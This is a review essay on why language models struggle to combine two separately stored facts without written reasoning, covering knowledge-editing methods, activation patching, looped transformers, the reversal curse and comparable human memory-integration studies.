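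The main test contains 213 MQuAKE questions in which the changed fact is the first hop and the second hop comes from pretraining. The models recalled 97–100% of the changed facts. The table gives their accuracy on the two-hop questions without written reasoning. CaKE is an editing method that trains the model on extra reasoning questions about each new fact, and LEGIBLE is Shi's method.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
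|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any change | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

To find out what fine-tuning had failed to change, Shi recorded the original model's vector at "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". After ordinary fine-tuning, the vector at the end of "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" was no closer to that "Latvia" vector than before.

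Shi then used activation patching to replace the phrase's vector with the recorded one, without changing any weights. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54–55% on one wording of the 213 questions. Accuracy reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%, so the improvement came from the particular entity rather than from disturbing the activations.

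In a separate test on unchanged facts, inserting the entity helped in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers but failed in late layers. This agrees with Biran's argument that a bridge entity can arrive too late.

LEGIBLE trains the network to produce the right vector itself, by adding two terms to the ordinary loss L_LM:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖hₜ(d) − eₜ(o)‖² / ‖eₜ(o)‖²

Here d is a phrase such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and hₜ(d) is the vector at its last token in layer t. The target, eₜ(o), is the original model's vector for Latvia in the same layer, taken from the sentence "This is about Latvia". L_read is the squared distance between the two, relative to the size of the target. L_keep uses the same kind of distance to keep the vectors for three other people's phrases close to their values in the original model. The weight w is 3. Shi sets t to the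 layer after which later tokens hardly depend on the bridge entity, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5.

This training requires no two-hop questions, yet LEGIBLE did better on the changed facts than the original models did on their own. It did about as well on the roughly three-quarters of questions whose wording didn't include a training phrase.

Changing only the target gives the most direct test of form. Shi kept the layer, weight and phrases the same. Accuracy was just 22–23% when the target was the vector for producing the name as an output, and 25–27% when it was the vector for the name as an input word. Balesni's two auxiliary losses used these kinds of target, which may be one reason they failed. The second lookup seems to need the richer representation that the network builds after several layers of processing the name, rather than either of these vectors.

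Shi also tried LEGIBLE on Balesni's invented people and real entities. It raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 11% to 41%.

The paper nevertheless overstates its result when it calls the second hop "intact". The original models could recall 86–91% of the second facts on their own, so even with the right vector in place, they failed on many questions whose second fact they could recall. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the response to either of two wordings. Under a stricter rule, which rejected responses that named the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE's accuracy fell to 45–53%, still above the 30–37% for the original facts.

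LEGIBLE also has side effects. After the method changed one fact, Qwen2.5 still correctly answered 66% of the questions it had previously got right about the same relation for other subjects, and Llama 3 did so for 46%. Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage, leaving Qwen2.5 at 42% and Llama 3 at 26%.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Lateness and missing copies are closely related explanations. Resolving the bridge entity late is a problem only if the later layers lack the second fact, and an extra copy of the fact in those layers would fix it. Back-patching could succeed under either explanation, because it sends the vector back to earlier layers that may hold the fact.

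The form of the bridge entity also seems to matter. Shi's comparison of targets kept the layer the same, so timing alone can't explain why one target worked and the others didn't. Yang's test may therefore have understated how well models can do the second hop. It moved the vector towards producing Stevie Wonder's name, and Shi's results suggest that a different direction would better help a model look up his mother.

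A need for double storage is compatible with Shi's results if pretraining often supplies the second copy, even though LEGIBLE changed only the first fact and the models could then use many second facts without extra training on them. Those second facts came from pretraining, where they may have appeared in enough contexts for the models to store them in several places, whereas Johnston's networks were given each fact in only a few fixed positions.

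The studies disagree about whether the bridge entity forms before the answer. Biran and colleagues describe that order, while Liu and colleagues found many questions for which the answer appeared first. Lindsey's example allows for both, because a direct association can bring up Austin while the model is still working through Texas. Researchers still disagree about how much each route contributes, and finding the layer where an entity first appears can't settle that question.

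None of these interventions solves the hardest case, in which both facts are invented. LEGIBLE copies the original model's representation of a familiar entity, and the original model has none for Hay. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" could create one, but the network would still need to store that fact in layers that can use it when the question mentions only Russ's spouse.

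## What training or design lets models combine stored facts?

Several groups have trained small transformers from scratch to find out what makes a stored fact available in the layers that handle the second hop. Training on two-hop questions makes a fact available there if it served as the second hop in one of those questions, but usually not otherwise. Networks that run the same layers twice can also combine many facts that never served as second hops in training.

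### Long training and its limit

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) designed the experiment that most later studies build on. They generated 2,000 entities, linked each one to random other entities through 20 facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. Each fact is a string of symbols, so "Russ is married to Hay" would become "Russ spouse Hay". The two-hop question of where Russ's spouse was born would become "Russ spouse birthplace", which the network has to complete with "Showing".

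The training data also contained two-hop questions with their answers, but the researchers built these from only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. In one run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact in the 95% group.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new questions about the same facts had not exceeded 9.2%. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on the new questions became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. However, accuracy on questions that combined two of the set-aside facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

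Wang and colleagues explain both results by how much the network has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers. Combining facts means storing at most 80,000 entries, including a second copy in the upper layers of each fact used as a second hop. Training included weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so favours the solution that requires less storage. Grokking happened sooner with stronger weight decay, as expected if this explanation is right, and also with a higher ratio of questions to facts. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no difference.

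If this is right, training does not push the network to store a second copy of a fact that is never used as a second hop. Results from a comparison task support this explanation. When the network compared two entities, such as two people by age, it retrieved both values in the same lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each. After long training, it could also compare entities using set-aside facts.

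On a harder version of the comparison task, facts stored in the weights worked better than facts in the prompt, the reverse of the usual pattern. The small network got 99.3% of comparisons right, though the answers followed only indirectly from its training data. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given thousands of facts in their prompts, scored 37.3% at best, where guessing would score 33.3%. Both of these large models are now old, and the small network had trained at length on this one set of facts. Still, the result shows that a model can use long training to work out consequences of stored facts in advance, when searching for them in a prompt would be difficult.

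### Which hop needs practice?

A fact is practised if it appeared in two-hop training questions, and unpractised if it appeared in training only on its own. A test question can combine two practised facts, two unpractised facts, or one of each in either order. Wang's experiment covered only the first two cases. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added the mixed ones.

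The network first memorised its training data, then learned to answer new questions about practised facts, and much later learned to combine an unpractised first hop with a practised second hop. It never learned to use an unpractised fact as the second hop.

Facts also had to appear in the right position during training. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second hop of all the training questions but left them in the first hop. The network then failed every test question that needed one of those facts as the second hop, while its other answers were unaffected. Facts that served as second hops more often during training also became usable sooner. A network trained only on two-hop questions, without the single facts, still learned to answer new two-hop questions, though it took longer.

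The difference between the hops comes partly from the order of the symbols. A transformer of this kind processes each symbol using only that symbol and the ones before it, so its activations at "spouse" are the same in "Russ spouse birthplace" as in "Russ spouse" alone. Training on individual facts therefore also trains the first hop. The second hop gets no such training, because "Hay birthplace" doesn't match any part of "Russ spouse birthplace".

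For this reason, Ye and colleagues call the success with unpractised first hops "illusory". That seems too strong, since the network does reach the right answer through the bridge entity. But the success was fragile, disappearing when the researchers removed the practised single facts from the training data. It also occurred when 80% of facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were. Johnston's networks, which needed practice in both positions, may not have met these conditions.

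### Why the second hop fails

Zhang and colleagues repeated the four tests with an eight-layer network and traced the failure inside it. Even after 3.5 million training steps, the network almost never answered correctly when the second hop was unpractised. The table compares it with a looped network, whose top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The last column gives results for the same type of looped network on natural-language questions built from Wikidata.

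| Which facts were practised | Standard network | Looped network | Looped network, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second hop only | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| First hop only | Almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | Almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

To examine the first hop, the researchers used a form of activation patching. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Kim's sister. While the standard network processed "Russ spouse birthplace", they replaced its layer 5 vector for Hay with the one it produced for "Kim sister". If the network represents Hay the same way in both contexts, it should still answer "Showing", Hay's birthplace.

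Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. It began to work with vectors from practised facts as accuracy rose on questions about two practised facts. Later, it began to work with vectors from unpractised facts, as accuracy rose on questions with an unpractised first hop. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirms that the network was using it.

This consistency seems to matter more than whether the vector contains the bridge entity's name. In Ye's network, the name could be read from 92% of the relevant vectors for practised facts even in the memorisation stage, when the network couldn't yet combine facts.

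Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests on the upper layers. In the first, they tried to predict the network's final vector at the relation token from an earlier layer's vector, using only a linear transformation. The prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect for single facts such as "Hay birthplace" but much worse for two-hop questions. In the second, they stopped the relation token from attending to the position that held the entity. Doing this in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced it to almost zero on two-hop questions.

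Both results suggest that when the network processes "Hay birthplace", it has already retrieved Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn Showing into an output. Training on this fact therefore teaches the upper layers to output an entity they receive, but not to get from Hay to Showing. In a two-hop question, Hay becomes available only in layer 5, so the upper layers would have to get from Hay to Showing, which they never learned to do.

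These tests show what the upper layers do, but not whether that behaviour causes the failure. The researchers got more direct evidence by retraining the upper layers. They fed layer 5 vectors for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answers to unpractised single facts. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the network had failed, even though it had seen no new two-hop questions. This result also fits the explanation by Wang and colleagues, since the retraining gives the upper layers the copy of the facts that they lacked.

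### Using the same layers twice

A looped network doesn't need a second copy of a fact, because its input goes through the same layers twice, so a fact stored there is available for both hops. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights this way let a network combine unpractised facts, though it learned to do so much more slowly than to combine practised ones.

The shared weights also affect how the network represents the bridge entity. On the second pass, the layers receive Hay as a vector they produced on the first, and they can reuse what they learned from the word "Hay" only if this vector is similar to the one for the input word. Zhang and colleagues compared the layer 5 vector for a bridge entity with the layer 1 vector for the same entity as an input word. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.81 in the looped network and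 about zero in the standard one. Shi's added loss term is meant to produce a similar match in existing models.

The researchers also tried to get the same benefit without shared weights by separately training the upper four layers on all the single facts as input words. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when the model had practised only the first hop, but it fell from over 80% to 6% when the model had practised only the second, and was about 4% when it had practised neither. Training the lower and upper halves separately raised accuracy to only 25% with practice on the second hop and 15% with practice on neither. A second copy of the facts in the upper layers is therefore not enough if the lower layers don't supply the bridge entity in a form that the upper layers can use.

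Results for looped networks vary considerably. Accuracy for two unpractised facts is 84% in the main results but 60% in an appendix, possibly because the networks differ in depth. A looped network based on Llama's architecture scored 54% on the symbolic version of this test, and one with only four layers scored about 10%, though deeper looped networks did better.

### Adding combined statements to the training text

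Changing the training text is easier than changing the architecture, and Karmim and colleagues tested nine ways to change the text. They divided their 100,000 invented people into two groups and trained the model on ordinary biographies of everyone, but only people in the first group also appeared in the added text. Each person's friends and enemies belonged to that person's group, so nobody in the second group served as a bridge entity in a combined statement.

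The added text came either as sentences or as bare triplets of subject, relation and object, and its combined statements either named the bridge entity or left it out. After this pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group. The table shows five of the nine versions for a small GPT-2 model.

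| Added text | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group | Single-fact accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triplets | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Combined sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Combined sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Combined triplets that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Combined sentences and triplets, of both kinds | 76% | 1% | 82% |

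Statements that name the bridge entity didn't help by themselves. A model that reads "Russ's friend Hay was born in May" can predict the month from "Hay", so it gets no practice at identifying Hay as Russ's friend. Statements that omit the name, such as "Russ's friend was born in May", are more like the test questions.

None of the nine versions helped the second group. In three of them, the model also lost many single facts about these people, which alone could have lowered two-hop accuracy. But it still failed the two-hop questions in versions where it kept most of those facts. With combined triplets that omit the bridge, a Llama-style model recalled 99% of the single facts about the second group but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions.

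The 76% may not reflect combining facts. If the added statements included the answers to the tested questions, the model could have recalled those answers, as with the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data. Karmim and colleagues themselves suggest that the added text creates associations about particular people, not a reusable method. This fits the accuracy on three-hop questions, which was only 1–2% even for the first group.

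They leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural texts could replace combined statements. The document-packing experiments offer some support for this, but the models in them wrote out the articles they recalled before answering.

### The identity bridge

An identity-bridge example is a training example in which the input and the correct output are the same entity. For the question about Russ, the network would receive "Hay" and have to answer "Hay". The example contains no new fact and no two-hop question.

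Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on single facts and added one such example for each bridge entity. In the simplest version, with one relation for each hop, the networks then answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, despite having seen none in training. Without the added examples, they failed.

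To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that gives every input token a row of scores, one for each possible output, and adds the rows together. The score of output y for the question is

score(y) = W(Russ, y) + W(spouse, y) + W(birthplace, y).

The rows for "spouse" and "birthplace" mainly determine whether the answer is a person or a town, so Russ's row has to favour the right town. It comes to do so in three steps:

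1. The single fact "Hay birthplace Showing" raises the score for Showing in Hay's row, and the identity-bridge example raises the score for Hay in the same row.
2. The fact "Russ spouse Hay" raises the score for Hay in Russ's row.
3. Training favours tables with few independent patterns. Russ's row and Hay's row both favour Hay, so the network makes them similar in other ways too, and Russ's row also comes to favour Showing.

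Without the identity-bridge example, the two rows have no such overlap. Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with one relation per hop, the right answer gets the highest score if and only if the training data includes these examples. Huang and colleagues used the same preference for few independent patterns to explain generalisation from facts about other people.

The network therefore takes a shortcut, answering from a learned association between Russ and Showing without looking up Hay. This suggests why the shortcut works less well as the number of relations grows. If Russ has a spouse and a boss, his row will favour both their birthplaces. The row for "spouse" adds the same scores whoever the question is about, so it can't reliably pick out the town where Russ's spouse was born. Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, and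 accuracy fell steadily in the one-layer network, in GPT-2 and in three networks with more modern architectures. In GPT-2, stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy and brought the representations of the bridge entity closer together, which may mean that the model relied less on the shortcut.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tested the identity bridge in a harder setting with 20 relations that could each occur in either hop. Their network learned the training data almost perfectly but answered none of the two-hop questions correctly. They call this an adaptation of the earlier experiment, not an exact replication, because the facts had a different structure and Lin's networks had only one second-hop relation. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether identity-bridge examples alone would be enough for the many relations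 in ordinary text.

Pretrained models can already repeat a word they are given, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this ability provides a natural identity bridge. To look for the resulting shortcut, they fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". When a model could answer the two-hop question, the author's birthplace usually became more probable. The model may have associated the novel directly with the city, but it could also have inferred that the prompt was about the author. Being able to repeat names can't be enough, since Balesni's models presumably could do so and still failed to combine two invented facts.

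### Practising the second hop without two-hop questions

Venuto and Venuto had more success with a different change to the training data. They kept the two-hop questions about practised facts and showed the network each one-hop fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, so "Hay birthplace" became "placeholder Hay birthplace". This puts "Hay" in the position where the network builds its representation of the bridge entity in "Russ spouse birthplace", and "birthplace" in the same position as in that question.

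With 200 entities and 20 relations, the network eventually answered all questions about two unpractised facts correctly. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, it improved more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

When trained without any two-hop questions, the network failed even on practised facts. It also failed on unpractised facts when the placeholder appeared with those facts but not with practised ones. Venuto and Venuto therefore suggest that the shared format leads the network to treat practised and unpractised facts alike, so the method it learned from practised facts extends to unpractised ones. They inferred this from training results and did not trace the mechanism inside the network.

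### Do these remedies teach a general skill?

A network with a general skill for combining stored facts could combine a new fact with others after learning it only on its own. The remedies differ in how much they require beyond that.

| Remedy | Two-hop material in training | What a new fact or entity needs |
|---|---|---|
| Long training | Required | Practice as a second hop |
| Combined statements about people | Required | Its own combined statements |
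| Identity bridge | Not required | An identity example for the bridge entity |
| Placeholder format | Required | A second appearance, after the placeholder |
| Looped layers | Required | Nothing further |

The identity bridge covers only the entities in its examples. When Lin and colleagues kept some of the examples and removed or corrupted the rest, accuracy closely followed the share they kept. In the smaller of the two placeholder experiments, showing only some of the unpractised facts in the new format likewise worked only partly. But the placeholder method does teach a general procedure, which the network learns from one group of facts and applies to another group that it has never seen combined.

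Looped networks come closest to a general skill at combining stored facts. In Zhang's tests, however, the facts that models had not practised combining still involved familiar entities and relations. Karmim's second group was a stricter test because the people in it had never appeared in any combined statement. Venuto and Venuto also cite recent looped models that handle longer chains of facts when they repeat their layers more often.

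The small-network results suggest a simple explanation for the failure that Balesni and colleagues found. The facts about their 243 test couples were all unpractised, and the standard small networks all failed on unpractised facts, even after millions of steps. The demonstrated couples also provided only 0.5 direct two-hop questions per single fact, compared with 7.2 in Wang's experiment.

Yet the rule that models need practice using facts as a second hop doesn't hold strictly in large pretrained models. Feng and colleagues trained OLMo on the mayor of Tokyo only as a standalone fact, and it could still use that fact as a second hop to rank the right answer near the top. OLMo's earlier training had covered Tokyo well, along with many other mayors, while the small networks had been trained on only a few thousand symbols. Ye and colleagues treat their own findings as preliminary guidance, since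 large models have much richer knowledge and probably use it differently. Small experiments can show that a particular kind of training is sufficient for a given architecture, but practice that small networks need may be unnecessary for a model trained on ordinary text.

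## Is the failure one of recall or of reasoning?

A model may fail to give the birthplace of Russ's spouse for one of three reasons. It may not have retrieved one of the facts. It may have retrieved both but been unable to draw the inference. Or it may have retrieved the spouse, Hay, in a form that the next step couldn't use, as Shi's patching experiments suggest.

Recall and reasoning are hard to separate. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places them on a continuum according to how much a model has to transform information before using it. By that standard, a two-hop question needs little reasoning, because each hop is an act of recall.

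### A rough formula

A simple way to divide up the failure is to write

two-hop accuracy = R₁ × R₂ × L,

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of first and second facts that the model recalls when asked about them separately, and L is how often it links two facts that it can recall. Nobody measures L directly. It is whatever remains after accounting for recall, so a low L could mean either that the model can't draw the inference or that it retrieves the bridge entity in an unusable form.

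When Balesni and colleagues combined invented facts with pretrained ones, Llama 3 8B recalled about 99% of the first and 65% of the second, and answered 20% of the two-hop questions. Linking therefore succeeded about 0.20/(0.99 × 0.65) = 31% of the time. The same calculation works for other experiments with direct answers:

| Model and facts | R₁ | R₂ | Two-hop accuracy | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
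| Llama 3 8B, both facts invented | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, invented and pretrained | 99% | 65% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, changed and pretrained, ordinary fine-tuning | 97–100% | 86–91% | 30% | 33–36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, changed and pretrained, LEGIBLE | 97–100% | 86–91% | 71% | 78–85% |

The inference has the same form in every row, but L ranges from zero to about 80% depending on how the model learned the facts. If models couldn't chain two facts, L should be low in every row. In the mixed case that Talmor and colleagues tested, accuracy was 99.7% when the stored belief was right, though on an easier, true-or-false task.

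The wrong answers also suggest that the models often recall the first fact and go no further. In 25–56% of their errors, the models that Shi changed by ordinary fine-tuning or CaKE answered with the bridge entity. However, fine-tuning had just trained them to produce that name, which may have made this error more likely.

### What the averages hide

Multiplying R₁ by R₂ assumes that recalling one fact is independent of recalling the other. The assumption hardly matters in Balesni's experiment because R₁ is 99%. The model must know both facts for 64–65% of the questions, and L is 31% either way. The assumption matters much more when a model misses many facts of both kinds. If R₁ and R₂ were both 65%, the model could know both facts for anything from 30% to 65% of the questions. With a two-hop accuracy of 20%, L could then be anywhere from 31% to 67%.

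L may also differ between kinds of question. Suppose a model recalls the second fact for all questions about well-known entities and links 40% of those facts, but recalls it for only 30% of questions about obscure entities and links none. If half the questions are of each kind, average recall is 65% and average two-hop accuracy is 20%, much as in Balesni's experiment. The formula again gives an L of 31%, although L is 40% for well-known entities and 0% for obscure ones. Accuracy varied widely between Balesni's types of question, so something similar could well be happening there.

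Correct guesses raise the estimate. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing right when it failed to combine the facts, Llama could score 20% by combining them for only about 11% of the questions, and L would fall to 17%.

Researchers have to measure recall under the same conditions as composition. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve. Frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the tested facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. Over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to retrieve facts it had stored.

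Suppose a model recalls 70% of facts directly and 88% after reasoning, and answers 40% of two-hop questions correctly without reasoning. Using 88% for both facts gives an L of 52%, while the correct figure of 70% gives 82%. A researcher who mixed the two conditions would attribute the errors mainly to linking when they were largely failures of recall.

### The reversal curse

If two-hop failures came from a difficulty with chaining, questions about one stored fact should cause no trouble. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that they do. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. Each group contained 30 facts in 30 wordings. They then asked questions in both directions. These are the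 results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction | Reverse question, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

Scoring partly explains the 50.0%, since a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name, but it doesn't explain the zeros. In all 12 training runs, across four model sizes, a model given the description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Training on other celebrities in both orders didn't help, nor did a much larger set of examples.

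The test with the fact in the prompt was easy because the relevant sentence came immediately before the question and the model could copy from it. But Lampinen and colleagues got near-perfect accuracy in a later version of this comparison, so the contrast doesn't depend on having a single sentence to copy.

A similar gap appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each direction appeared in training, and GPT-4 may sometimes have declined to give information about private individuals. However, older Llama models that had not been trained to withhold information showed the same pattern.

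Getting from "A is B" to "B is A" takes almost no reasoning, and the models do it easily when the sentence is in their context. After training on "A is B", they can also recall B when given A. The failure is in recalling A when given B, as Zhu's analysis of training would predict.

Experiments that change how models are trained support this explanation. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. These methods change which cues lead to the fact, without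 teaching the model that identity is symmetrical.

### Facts that models can state but not use

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested other simple operations in a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and the models could then state almost everyone's birth date and university major. They trained the models further on questions about some of the people, then tested them on the same kinds of question about others.

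One question was whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Others were whose major was luckier, or by how much, based on an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each major. The models either answered directly or wrote out the month or majors first.

| Question | People in the training questions | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
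| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Failed recall alone accounts for most of the errors that remained when the models wrote the fact first. In the test with 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it then always judged a right month correctly and guessed after a wrong one, it would score 91.0% + 9.0% × 50% = 95.5%, close to the actual 94.2%. When the task was to subtract one person's birth month from another's, the model wrote each person's month correctly 78.1% of the time. Squaring that figure to cover both people and allowing for lucky guesses gives a predicted score of 64.2%, compared with an actual 61.5%. In the earlier formula, L is therefore almost 1 once the model has written the facts.

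The models had the facts and could perform the operation, but often couldn't apply it to a fact they hadn't written down. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a fundamental limitation. That is too strong for questions about months, where direct answers reached 95% accuracy with enough training, although there are only twelve months to learn. Comparing majors is a better candidate for such a limitation, because accuracy stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. But that comparison requires recalling two people's majors and then two scores, so it tests several chained lookups rather than the use of a single fact.

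The clearest case involves hardly any reasoning. A model could give someone's full birth date, "October 2, 1996", and still fail when asked only for the year. In the training biographies, the year always followed the month and day, and the model apparently needed to produce those first. Similarly, when a person's employer always came before the employer's city, a model could name the company and then the city, but did much worse when asked for the city first.

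Allen-Zhu and Li's companion study on storing and extracting knowledge traces such failures to where the model stores a fact. Training on varied biographies made facts easier to use because it led the models to store a person's details at the person's name. Without that variety, the details were spread over the other words of the biography, and the models couldn't retrieve them from a question containing only the name.

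This makes the three possible failures look less distinct. Whether the model can recall a fact depends on the cue, and the recall test supplies an easy one, the name "Hay". If the model's internal representation of Russ's spouse doesn't work as a cue, the model has failed to recall Hay's birthplace, even though it passed the recall test.

Sometimes a model retrieves the facts but fails at the next operation. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found this in two large open models adding two recalled numbers. When the models got the sum wrong, the researchers could still detect both numbers in the activations but not their sum.

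### What writing first can and can't recover

Written reasoning greatly raises two-hop accuracy. Part of this gain may come from better recall rather than better linking, because reasoning also helps models recall single facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, using 2,000 questions that mostly required one fact. With up to 100 attempts at each question, the models found more right answers when they reasoned first, and in one case nearly twice as many.

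The researchers propose two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- **Extra computation.** They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just being in reasoning mode.
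- **Factual priming.** They took the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This helped more than meaningless text of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model answered correctly when it was given the first nine.

Neither mechanism breaks a question into steps, so written reasoning may raise two-hop accuracy partly by improving R₁ and R₂ rather than L. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones, but they had too few complex questions to be sure. Filler tokens may also help partly by improving R₁ and R₂, though this is less likely in Greenblatt's tests, where Claude Opus 4.5 already recalled almost all the individual facts.

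Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, compared chaining and reversal in the same model. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about invented categories, then rewarded it for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning about what it had learned. The model answered syllogisms, which require two stored facts, almost as accurately as it did with all the documents in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts that was not used in the reasoning training. On reversals that no other stored facts could help with, it remained far less accurate than it was with the documents in its prompt.

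The model's reasoning on Berglund's celebrities shows why. When asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, the model went through the names it remembered one at a time. It rejected Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and then Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards. Each time it recalled the description from the name, the direction it had learned, and it never recalled a name from a description. This method works only if the right name comes up and the model checks it correctly, and accuracy on a single attempt was low. The conditions were also favourable, since there were only 120 names and the researchers had trained the model to produce them at random.

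In a two-hop question, writing down the bridge entity, "Hay", supplies the missing cue. A reversed question has no bridge entity because the missing name is the answer itself, so more steps help only by letting the model try more names.

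## How often do people combine facts they learned separately?

People can also know two connected facts without combining them. The psychologist Patricia Bauer and her colleagues teach people pairs of new facts on separate occasions, then ask a question that requires both. Six-year-olds answered correctly about two-thirds of the time and university students about half the time, although the students had much more to remember. Four-year-olds rarely produced the answer, but they could often pick it from three options. Bauer calls the ability self-derivation through memory integration, because a person who succeeds produces a fact that nobody taught them.

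### Two stories about a ladybug

*Going Beyond the Facts* (Bauer and San Souci, 2010) introduced the procedure with 15 four-year-olds and 15 six-year-olds. In one story, the wind blows a ladybug out to sea, where a dolphin greets her by clicking and squeaking. In another, the ladybug learns that dolphins live in groups called pods. The children then had to answer the question "How does a pod talk?" Neither story alone contains the answer, which requires combining the two facts through the bridge entity, dolphins.

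For each child, the session went as follows:

1. An experimenter read the first story aloud twice, along with an unrelated story.
2. The child did other activities for about 15 minutes.
3. The experimenter read the second story twice, along with another unrelated one.
4. After another 15 minutes of activities, the experimenter asked the open-ended question about pods.
5. The experimenter asked about the single facts, such as how a dolphin talks.
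6. Children who had missed the question about pods heard it again with three possible answers: by rubbing noses, by clicking and squeaking, or by cell phone.

The order of the questions matters, because asking about the single facts first would have reminded the children of what they needed.

The unrelated stories served as a control. Each taught only one fact from another pair. For example, a child heard that Mauna Loa is the world's largest volcano, but never that the largest volcano is in Hawaii. Children who could still say where Mauna Loa is must have known it already or guessed. The table shows how often the children succeeded, including in a second experiment where 15 other four-year-olds got extra practice with the single facts.

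| Group | Open-ended, both facts taught | Open-ended, one fact taught | Open-ended or multiple choice, both taught | Open-ended or multiple choice, one taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 13% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Four-year-olds, extra practice | 33% | 3% | 87% | 53% |
| Six-year-olds | 67% | 17% | 93% | 63% |

The open-ended results are convincing for the six-year-olds, who seldom produced an answer when they had heard only one fact. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because a child guessing among three options is right a third of the time. The four-year-olds in the first experiment scored exactly at that level when they had heard one fact. Their 67% score with both facts is what we would expect if about half of them knew the answer and the rest guessed.

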